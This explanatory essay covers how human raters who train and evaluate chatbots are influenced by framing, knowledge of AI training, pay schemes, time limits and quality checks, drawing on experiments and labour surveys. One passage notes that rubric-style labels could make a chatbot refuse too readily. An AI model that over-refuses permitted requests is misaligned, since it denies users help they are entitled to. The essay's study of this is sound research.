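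The groups may have differed only because the second had a better idea of the setting. An outfit that shows an ordinary amount of skin for a party may show a lot for an office. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group about the features but told them what the answers would help to evaluate, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This came close to telling them how their answers would be used, but the difference remained. The added context had no significant effect on the labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it raised the share with significantly different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. A developer that wants to know whether answers break a rule should therefore probably ask raters that directly, instead of asking about features and adding a sentence of background.

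Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the verdicts of people who had read the policy as correct. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people had found none. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to policy-based labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

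This result depends partly on the choice of test, since a classifier trained to imitate one group will usually match that group best. Balagopalan and colleagues defend their choice by saying that these systems are supposed to reproduce the judgments people would make. But they leave open whether people should establish the facts before judging or judge first and then give reasons. A landlord who wanted strict enforcement might prefer the harsher classifier.

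Rubrics resemble the first method because they also build a verdict from separate criteria. This experiment didn't include chatbot answers, but if the same difference appears with them, it could make a chatbot too cautious. For example, a rater might agree that "rest and drink plenty of water" is personal medical advice but not consider it a violation.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

Most raters know that their labels will train some kind of AI. That knowledge could affect their answers, and researchers have studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

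*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants heard that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and others heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI later.

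An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Online participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told them that half came from an AI and half from other people, and classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise.

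In the first experiment, 110 people trained an AI that they expected to face in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the 103 people who heard nothing about training, but the groups did not differ on fair offers. They may have done this to earn more later, because a fairer AI would pay them more in the next session. The second experiment therefore included 107 people who heard that only other participants would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more often than the 101 who heard nothing about training.

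TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version of the experiment in which participants were told that nobody in the study would face the AI. The results were similar, even though a fairer AI would not have helped any of the other players. So the obvious interpretation, that people wanted the AI to treat others well, may not explain the results.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. A strategic participant would have accepted low offers, both for the money and to teach the AI to accept them in the next session, but participants rejected them anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on strategy. Kool had similarly cautioned in the university's account of the 2024 paper that participants "may not really be thinking about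 the future consequences".

In every round of the 2023 experiments, people who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", while the others saw neither. Some of those training the AI may also have rejected stingy offers because these reminders made them feel watched. An experiment that showed everyone the webcam and changed only the words would separate the two explanations.

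In the 2024 experiments, participants could play again after hearing that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, though some people may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. If raters do the same, a standard they adopt on one project could affect their labels on the next, even if the second client wants something different.

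Developers can't assume that everyone will read information about how their work will be used. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to contribute, but most didn't read the information. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about the training.

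Participants chose whether to read the explanation, so the evidence that reading it changes behavior is weaker than it first appears. The readers may already have differed from the others, since people who are curious about how an AI will treat future players may also dislike unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations produced similar reading times and similar changes in behavior, so longer explanations seem to have little advantage.

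This suggests that a clause in a contractor's agreement saying that labels "may be used to train models" will probably have little effect. It also means that raters on the same project can follow different standards because some read the briefing and others skipped it. Their disagreements might look like carelessness, and an AI company that removed the raters in the minority could end up removing those who had read the briefing.

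The effect could be larger or smaller for raters than for players in the game. Players had to give up money to influence the AI, whereas a rater can usually choose answer B instead of answer A without giving anything up. But raters also have instructions and reviewers to restrain them, and they are supposed to report a judgment, while the players were deciding what to do with their own money.

### Whether one answer can change anything

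Economists have long worried about a similar problem in surveys. Governments sometimes ask people how much they would pay to protect an endangered species or improve a landscape, because these have no market price. The answers may be unreliable if people think nobody will act on them. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) applies standard economic theory to such surveys. A survey is "consequential" if respondents care about the possible outcomes and believe their answers might influence what happens.

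Suppose a survey asks whether a town should plant trees and charge every household for them. Let U₁ be how well off a respondent would be with the trees and the charge, and U₀ how well off they would be without either. Let Δp be the amount by which answering "yes" instead of "no" raises the probability that the town plants the trees. The respondent's expected gain from answering "yes" is:

Δp × (U₁ − U₀)

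A positive Δp is a gain for people who want the trees at that price and a loss for people who don't, so both groups do best by answering truthfully, even if Δp is one in a million. If Δp is zero, every answer has the same value, so the respondent has no material reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

This works only if the answer has no other consequences. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, give the example of a vote on school funding. A voter who prefers the proposed budget to the current one might still vote against it strategically, expecting the district to return with a smaller proposal that they like even more.

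In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson. Groups voted on whether every member would pay for and receive a ticket stub from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the record for consecutive games played. The researchers varied the chance that the vote would be binding and, in some groups, let the vote affect another way of getting the stub. The results were consistent with the theory, and the researchers argue that such evidence casts doubt on many experiments that ask people purely hypothetical questions.

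A field experiment suggests that a tiny chance of influence may not be enough in practice. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) asked Quebec residents to vote on projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. Three groups faced real payments under different voting rules, and their votes implied similar willingness to pay. A fourth group paid nothing and was told only that the researchers would share their answers with policymakers. Their answers implied a different willingness to pay, unless the researchers counted only people who believed they had more than a "weak" chance of influencing policy.

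The researchers didn't assign those beliefs. People who trust the government to listen may also answer surveys more conscientiously, so persuading a skeptic that their answers count might not have the same effect. The result should still concern AI companies, because a rater whose label is one of hundreds of thousands could reasonably think it is unlikely to change anything.

The theory fits raters imperfectly. It explains which answer a person has reason to give once they know what they prefer, but a rater may need ten minutes of reading to find out which answer is better. Suppose a label has a one-in-100,000 chance of improving the finished model, and the rater would pay $50 for that improvement. Their expected benefit from the label is a twentieth of a cent. Two extra minutes of careful reading would cost them $1 if they value their time at $30 an hour. So a selfish rater who would prefer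 to give the right answer still wouldn't have nearly enough reason to do the reading needed to find it.

The calculation changes if the rater cares about other people. If the improvement is worth one cent to each of ten million users, it is worth $100,000 in total, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing it is worth $1. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an unselfish person could sensibly take care over one label among thousands. Carson and colleagues mention that people may put more effort into a decision when it is more likely to count, which would make their answers less noisy.

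Vossler and colleagues show that people have reason to answer a series of yes-or-no questions truthfully if, among other conditions, each answer affects at most one policy and no policy depends on more than one question. RLHF does not meet this condition, because every comparison helps train the same reward model.

A rater who knows how their answers will be used may have a reason to answer strategically. For example, a rater who thinks chatbots refuse too many requests might prefer an answer that complies with a dangerous request, even though the chatbot should refuse it, to make the model refuse less. But the conditions that are sufficient for truthful answers haven't been proven necessary, so raters may still answer truthfully without them. Few raters could predict the effect of a single label well enough to influence the model this way, and the ultimatum-game experiments suggest that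 many people don't try.

Paid raters also have a more immediate concern, which is keeping their jobs. If they think a reviewer will compare their label with an expected answer, they may give the answer they think the reviewer wants. This can make them more accurate when the reviewer is right about a fact, but it can also hide honest disagreement that the developer needed to hear.

### What the developer is asking raters to be

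Knowing how their labels will be used can help raters apply the right standard, but it can also encourage them to label according to how they want the model to behave. Whether this distorts the labels depends on the role the developer has given the raters.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the "extension" model, raters apply the developer's preferences to cases that its staff don't have time to judge. Under the "evidence" model, they provide evidence about either facts, such as the correct dose of a drug, or what their community believes. Under the "authority" model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

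| Role | A question that suits it | How knowing the use can help | What would count as distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applier of a rule | "Which answer best fits the company's policy?" | It shows which policy and which product the rater should have in mind | Replacing the policy with the rater's own wishes |
| Witness | "Is the dose in this answer correct?" | It shows how precise the rater needs to be | Changing the reported facts to influence the model |
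| Representative | "Should a chatbot be allowed to give this answer?" | It shows what the rater is helping to decide | Misstating one's real view for tactical advantage |

How to interpret the rejections of unfair offers depends on what the researchers wanted to learn. If they wanted to know which offers people normally accept, telling participants about the AI training distorted the data. If they wanted to know how people think an AI should divide money, the informed participants may have given better answers, because someone can accept $2 as better than nothing without endorsing an AI that keeps the other $8.

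The wording of a question can unintentionally push raters into a role. Coyne points out that asking whether a system should be able to produce an output invites people to exercise authority, while asking whether they think most people would find it offensive invites them to report what others think. So a developer that tells raters how their answers to a factual question will be used might, without meaning to, lead them to answer with what they think the rule should be instead of reporting the facts.

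Developers have differed in how closely they guide raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences" when they trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. OpenAI's raters therefore needed to know what the researchers wanted, but too much guidance could have made the judgments of Anthropic's raters less independent than Anthropic wanted. Coyne notes that Anthropic nevertheless discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, which may have had this effect.

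Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI asked raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whether they should judge harmlessness by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects this kind of ambiguity partly explains why raters often disagree. Raters could all be working carefully and still disagree because they are answering different questions.

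Coyne recommends having raters judge each quality of an answer separately and choosing their role for each one. For an answer about medication, qualified raters could act as witnesses to whether the dose is correct, while others apply the company's preferences about tone. On a politically controversial question, the developer might ask a representative group whether the chatbot should take a position. This would take more work than collecting one overall preference, and someone would still have to decide how much each judgment counts.

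Coyne argues that raters gain the authority of representatives only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be guided by them. Contractors don't meet that standard if a vendor recruits them for their skills and drops them when they disagree too often with the client. Some of their views about how a chatbot should behave may be right, but a developer can't claim the public's consent on the basis of their labels.

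## How piece rates and time limits affect care

Even a rater who knows exactly what the developer wants needs time to read both answers, and on many platforms that time comes out of the rater's own earnings. As *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) notes, Amazon Mechanical Turk's default is a flat fee for each task. Under a piece rate like this, what a rater earns in an hour depends on speed:

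hourly earnings = piece rate × 60 / minutes per task

Suppose a comparison pays $0.50. A rater who spends four minutes reading each pair of answers carefully earns $7.50 an hour, while one who rushes through each pair in a minute earns $30. Each careful comparison therefore costs the rater $1.50 in lost pay, because the extra three minutes would be enough for three more rushed comparisons.

Raising the fee doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. At $1 per comparison, the careful rater earns $15 an hour and the hurried one $60, so hurrying still pays four times as much. Refusing to pay for bad labels may not be enough either. If reviewers rejected half of the hurried rater's work at the original fee, the hurried rater would still earn $15 an hour, twice as much as the careful one.

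The example applies only if there is always another task. If a platform gave each rater only twenty comparisons a day, hurrying would save time but wouldn't increase the day's pay. The incentive to hurry is strongest when raters share a queue, as on the project where Katya competed with hundreds of others, because whoever finishes first can claim the next task.

### Paying for the part that can be counted

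Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a general economic account of this problem. They consider jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

In a simple version for raters, let t₁ be the effort that goes into finishing tasks and t₂ the effort that goes into checking the answers. The employer pays a₁ for each unit of the first and a₂ for each unit of the second. If C is the cost of effort to the rater, and depends only on the total, the rater chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize:

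a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An employer who can count finished tasks but can't measure checking can pay a piece rate only for finished tasks. Moving effort from checking to finishing then raises the rater's pay, so a rater who cares only about money stops checking. Under a fixed wage, the rater earns nothing extra by neglecting either part. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output. Their result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward for each piece of it.

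They also suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs. A developer could pay one person for each citation they look up, because a reviewer can easily confirm whether the citation exists, and pay someone else by the hour to judge tone. But much of a rater's work can't be split this way, since nobody can choose the better answer without reading both.

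Most people care about more than money. If a rater personally values each unit of checking at v, out of pride or concern for the chatbot's users, then in this simple model they keep checking as long as v is greater than a₁. A rater who learns that their labels stopped a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose may value checking more. A rater who never sees results has one less reason to accept $7.50 an hour when $30 is available.

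Raters who aren't told about their errors may also not notice when hurrying causes them. A rater who cuts the time spent on each task from four minutes to two and hears no complaints may sincerely conclude that two minutes is enough.

It is unclear how much either effect matters. Knowing the purpose barely changed the accuracy of Chandler and Kapelner's workers, and such information seems unlikely to offset a fourfold difference in pay. Kosfeld and colleagues varied both the point of the work and the piece rate, but their students made too few typing errors to show whether a piece rate does more harm when people see no point in their work.

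### Experiments with the amount and timing of pay

If the arithmetic is right, raising a piece rate should lead people to do more work but not better work. Mason and Watts found this in 2009. In one of their experiments, which Watts described in a lecture covered by The Penn Gazette, people put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. The images were taken two seconds apart, so this was hard when traffic was slow. People who were paid more did more of the work but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts suspected that the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than the others.

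Accounts of this experiment differ on what the extra money was for. The Gazette describes it as a bonus for accuracy, while *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) describes a fixed payment for each completed task. A fixed payment would have given people no financial reason to be more accurate.

Mao and colleagues ran a more direct test of how the method of payment affects care. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness. A planet passing in front of its star causes a small dip in brightness, which is easy to miss when the graph is noisy. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to earn 3.31 cents per graph, 1.97 cents per dip marked, or 8 cents per minute, regardless of accuracy.

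| | Paid per graph | Paid per mark | Paid per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21.4 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Marks per graph | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| Share of real dips that workers found | 45.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and they were more accurate on both measures. They were also idle for more of the session, about 15% compared with 10%, but that explains only a small part of the extra time per graph. On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the graph found the smallest share of the dips.

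Mao and colleagues got more accurate work when they paid by the minute, but at these rates each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than the fee per graph. A developer might do better to buy the cheaper labels and have more people judge each item, unless hurrying makes them all miss the same faint dips.

The workers paid for each mark reported more dips than anyone else, and more of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues don't think this requires dishonesty, because someone looking at an ambiguous graph may unconsciously "see" what they are paid to find. A red-teamer paid for each reported flaw has a similar reason to count borderline answers as failures.

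Workers spent an average of four times the five-second minimum on each graph, even though they were paid a fee per graph and would have earned money faster by clicking through as soon as the software allowed. Many said they quit because they weren't sure they were doing the job well. Some feared that a rejection would damage their approval rating, which other employers use to screen applicants, and some didn't want to supply bad data. Error feedback might have kept these people working. Without it, a project can lose some of its more conscientious workers and keep those who never doubt themselves.

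Piece rates don't always reduce quality. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of the windshield company Safelite, where productivity rose by 44% after a switch from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, and it also helps that customers notice a leaking windshield. Hardly anyone can trace a chatbot's bad answer back to one careless label.

Paying for tasks in batches is another option. Mason and Watts found that people put in more effort when they had to finish a set of tasks before being paid. *Pay It Backward* (Ikeda and Bernstein, 2016) tested a similar scheme over 20 days with 300 mobile phone customers in Japan. When someone entered an area with poor reception, an app invited them to answer a two- or three-minute survey about it. Some earned 50 yen (about 40 cents) for each survey, and others earned 500 yen after every tenth.

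People on the batch scheme completed 57% of the surveys, compared with 49% for those paid for each one. Their answers were about as accurate. In a sample that the researchers checked against GPS locations, 88.6% of the batch group's answers were correct, compared with 89.2% for the others. Even so, when Ikeda and Bernstein asked participants to rank the payment methods, 62% preferred payment for each task. Some disliked the batch scheme because an unfinished set of ten earned nothing.

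We can learn little about hurrying from this experiment, because the app sent at most five invitations a day. People couldn't earn more by rushing through surveys, so neither scheme gave them much reason to be careless. The batch scheme might work less well for raters on unstable projects, because a vendor that cancelled a project after a rater's ninth comparison would owe nothing for any of the nine.

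In a field experiment in an online labor market, Chen and Horton found that workers soon came to expect the rate they had been earning and tended to quit when the employer proposed a lower one. A reasonable explanation made them more willing to accept the cut. The experiment also found some evidence that workers who heard an unreasonable explanation did worse work afterwards. Mercor's poorly explained pay cut for the people tagging Instagram videos could have led them to quit or to do worse work.

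### Hourly pay with a timer

Time limits can put hourly raters under pressure like that of a piece rate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because of the limits, and 33% did so frequently every week.

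One interviewee, who works for the vendor Telus, checks whether videos break YouTube's rules. The worker described having five minutes for a video that might last three hours, and understood that Telus would pay for only five minutes if the check took ten. Other Telus workers reported a wage of $14 an hour. At that rate, five minutes is worth $1.17, so someone who took ten would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour. For any task that runs over its limit:

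hourly earnings = hourly wage × time limit / minutes taken

This is the piece-rate formula again, with a fee of $1.17, except that the pressure to work faster ends once the worker is within the time limit. Unlike someone paid per task, who always gains by going faster, someone paid $14 an hour gains nothing by finishing a five-minute task in one minute, unless a supervisor also rewards speed.

Outlier sometimes set harsher limits. A former worker said that tasks on some projects expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. On an adversarial testing project, red-teamers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if they didn't.

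Paying red-teamers only for successful attacks gives them a strong reason to use familiar ones. Suppose a two-hour attempt pays $40 if it succeeds, a known trick works 80% of the time, and a new idea works 20% of the time. The known trick earns an average of $32 and the new idea earns $8, even though the new idea is more likely to reveal a flaw that the developer hasn't seen. The rule also discourages people from testing the strongest models. If a model withstands two hours of skilled attacks, that is useful evidence of its safety, but the developer may never hear about it.

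An employer can make raters hurry without cutting their pay. A worker for Digitive, which supplies raters for Google projects, recalled a manager telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Expectations about quality were much less clear. Only 14% of respondents said the measures they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear, and some said they never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. Raters who know exactly how fast they work but can only guess how accurate they are will naturally focus more on speed.

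Some raters also lacked the knowledge to do their tasks well at any speed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% were "regularly" assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. That figure includes people who said it happened about once a month, while 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

These percentages may not be typical of American raters. The survey's organizers tested the questions on union members, then circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks, where people with complaints had more reason to respond. Telus and GlobalLogic, which both supply raters to Google, were among the employers with the most respondents. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which is campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic, presented the findings as a concern for policymakers when it announced them that September. The survey measured opinions about time limits, so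 it can't show how many labels were wrong because of them.

Bansal (2025) heard similar complaints in interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for the Guardian investigation *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 within about six months of starting. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

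Fifteen minutes might be plenty of time to rate a description of a beach holiday. Reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes, which leaves eleven for checking facts. If the answers are about cancer treatment and contain twenty factual claims, the rater has about half a minute to check each one.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity. Within days they were asking why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in it. She imagined someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis, searching for the words she was editing, but thinking about that person didn't give her any more time for the task.

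Another GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that raters had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". Google replied that suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many sources of data it uses to measure how well its systems work. It said they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Google's reply doesn't address the time limits. It also doesn't show that careless ratings are harmless, because a company that uses ratings to measure its systems may also use them to decide which version to release. If hurried raters tend to prefer confident answers with invented facts, the company could choose the worse version. Bansal's interviews add detail to the survey but aren't fully independent of it, since both included GlobalLogic workers and some people may have taken part in both.

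Companies have legitimate reasons to set time limits. A vendor that pays by the hour needs some protection against people who leave a task open while they do something else, and a rater who gets faster with practice may be just as accurate. Limits can also help workers, and *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* recommends them for flat-fee tasks to make earnings more equal and predictable. But workers benefit only if the limit allows enough time for careful work. A vendor could check this by giving some raters twice as long for the same items and comparing their accuracy with that of the other raters.

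### Letting a language model do the work

Language models make hurrying even easier. A chatbot can write in seconds a summary that takes a person ten minutes, which multiplies what a worker can earn at a piece rate. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize scientific abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier that recognizes machine-written text.

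The researchers then repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic studies. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model, although the instructions warned that someone would inspect some of the summaries. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate fell from 27.6% without preventive measures to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use language models and displayed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Of 31 workers whose text or timing showed that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it.

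The machine-written summaries kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for summaries that seemed to be human, but they were much more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating. In their experiment, directly asking people not to use the models seemed to make the remaining human summaries slightly worse.

If a rater produces a preference label by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict, the developer pays for a human judgment but gets a model's, which it could have bought far more cheaply. The verdict may be right, but the developer will count it as independent human evidence, and if many raters consult the same chatbot, they will all repeat its biases.

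The 2023 estimates are a poor guide to how common AI use is among these workers in 2026. Today's models are far better, and even in 2023 some could read text in images, which gets around one of the obstacles the researchers used. A classifier also has no prose to examine when a worker only selects an answer. Cox reported in 2026 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, so vendors clearly see a problem.

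Employers sometimes encourage raters to use chatbots. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something. He said the managers wanted an answer in five minutes rather than an hour of research. Bansal reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise. They were supposed to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The change may have made a chatbot more tempting to someone facing an astrophysics question under a time limit.

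### Better-paid experts

Specialists who earn $150 an hour have less need to hurry if they are paid for all the time they spend, because working carefully doesn't lower their pay. But the company has more reason to rush them, since four minutes of their time costs $10, compared with about $1 for someone on $16 an hour.

There is little direct evidence about how carefully this group works. The experiments on pay involved online workers and phone customers who earned small amounts, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents had a median wage of $15 an hour. Expertise didn't guarantee better conditions. One respondent with a PhD said a vendor had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, had given them the same work as everyone else. At Outlier, a reviewer who didn't know the subject marked down a business expert's work. Managers advised workers in that position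 not to appeal but to raise their average by completing more good tasks, which again rewarded volume.

Mason and Watts's results suggest that higher pay alone won't make specialists more careful. But a specialist who fears losing a $150-an-hour job for poor work has a strong reason to read both answers, as long as the company can tell careful work from careless work.

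## How careless rating is detected and accuracy rewarded

A company can reward careful rating only if it can tell which ratings are careful. A vendor can give raters tasks with known answers, compare raters with one another, have a second person review their work, repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, or time them. Each method detects some kinds of carelessness and misses others.

### Tasks with known answers

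Check items look like ordinary tasks, but the company already knows the right answer. For example, a rater might have to compare two answers about the boiling point of water, one correct and one badly wrong. A rater who reads both should almost always choose correctly, while someone clicking at random will be wrong half the time.

A vendor needs many check items to judge raters fairly. Suppose it keeps raters who get at least 8 out of 10 right. Someone clicking at random has about a 5% chance of passing. A hurried rater who gets 60% of check items right has a 17% chance, and a careful rater who gets 80% right has a 68% chance, so the vendor would lose nearly a third of its careful raters. With 100 check items and a pass mark of 70, over 99% of the careful raters would pass and fewer than 3% of the hurried ones. But if 5% of tasks are check items, a rater who does 15 comparisons an hour needs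 more than 130 hours to complete 100 check items, and some projects are canceled within days.

The choice of items also matters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a rater who reads properly on a share θ of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of attentive people would prefer answer A, the chance that this rater picks A is:

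θp + (1 − θ)/2

When every attentive person prefers A, the chance that a rater picks A rises from 50% for someone who never reads to 100% for someone who always does. When only 70% of attentive people prefer A, the chance rises from 50% to 70%. The item then barely separates careful raters from careless ones, and three in ten careful raters fail it because their taste differs.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend check items that have a near-certain answer and look like the rest of the work. In their experiments on Prolific, such items revealed raters' behavior better than the instructed checks common in surveys, such as telling people to select "strongly agree" to prove they are reading.

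But check items with near-certain answers tend to be easy, so a rater can pass them all and still guess whenever a comparison takes thought. A rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass if the better answer is longer in most check items.

### Comparing raters with one another

Agreement between raters is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two people gave the same label, but it can be misleading. If two people label answers as safe or unsafe, and each marks a random 90% of them safe without reading any, they will both choose "safe" for about 81% of the answers and "unsafe" for about 1%, so they will agree about 82% of the time.

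Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two people, observed and chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0. If two raters instead compare answers A and B, each choosing A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 82% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.64.

Kappa can reveal random clicking but not a shortcut that raters share. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree every time and get a perfect kappa of 1. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* points out that combining several Mechanical Turk workers' answers cannot correct a bias they share.

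Two careful raters can disagree on a preference label without either being wrong. One may like a brief answer and the other a thorough one. If a company pays for agreement, both have a reason to guess what most raters will say.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to reward honest opinions when nobody can know the truth. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than people predicted. If raters expect 20% of their colleagues to prefer the blunter answer and 30% do, those who chose it score well despite being in the minority. Prelec showed that people maximize their expected score by telling the truth, even if they think few others agree with them. A related bonus scheme, the peer truth serum, increased accuracy by up to 80% in the Mechanical Turk experiments.

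These schemes reward raters for reporting their opinions honestly, but a rater can form an honest opinion after reading two sentences of each answer. The schemes also require an extra question or a more complicated payment rule, which raters may not understand or trust.

### A second reader

A reviewer can notice things that no automatic check would find, such as an invented citation or a written explanation that doesn't match the rating. This works best when the reviewer has more knowledge or time than the rater. The business expert's experience at Outlier showed that the reviewer there may know less than the rater.

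Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert review as the industry's usual method of quality control, but argue that it works poorly for preference labels because attentive people have different preferences. If 70% of careful people would prefer A, two careful people will agree on only 58% of such comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), while a rater who flips a coin will agree with the reviewer on 50%. A company would need to review about 150 of a rater's comparisons for that gap to be twice the standard error.

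Liu and colleagues suggest comparing each rater's choices with their own earlier ones instead. A rater who firmly prefers A should choose it again a week later, even if the reviewer disagrees. Someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice only half the time.

Repeated questions also miss some bad ratings. A rater may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. A rater who always prefers longer answers will be consistent, and so will one who has misunderstood the instructions, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

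### Answers without opinions

Inconsistent raters aren't always careless. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave what looked like random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contains many non-attitudes. In their account, a real preference stays much the same over time and under different wording, fits with the person's related views and predicts what they would choose, while a non-attitude does none of these things. People construct other preferences on the spot from whatever they notice, and these fall between the two because they contain some information but may change with the context.

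One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. A rater saw the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores are hard to explain as an opinion. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

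Researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as misreading, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. These classifications are the researchers' own interpretations. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

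Wording had a large effect in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request worded differently. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, people's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

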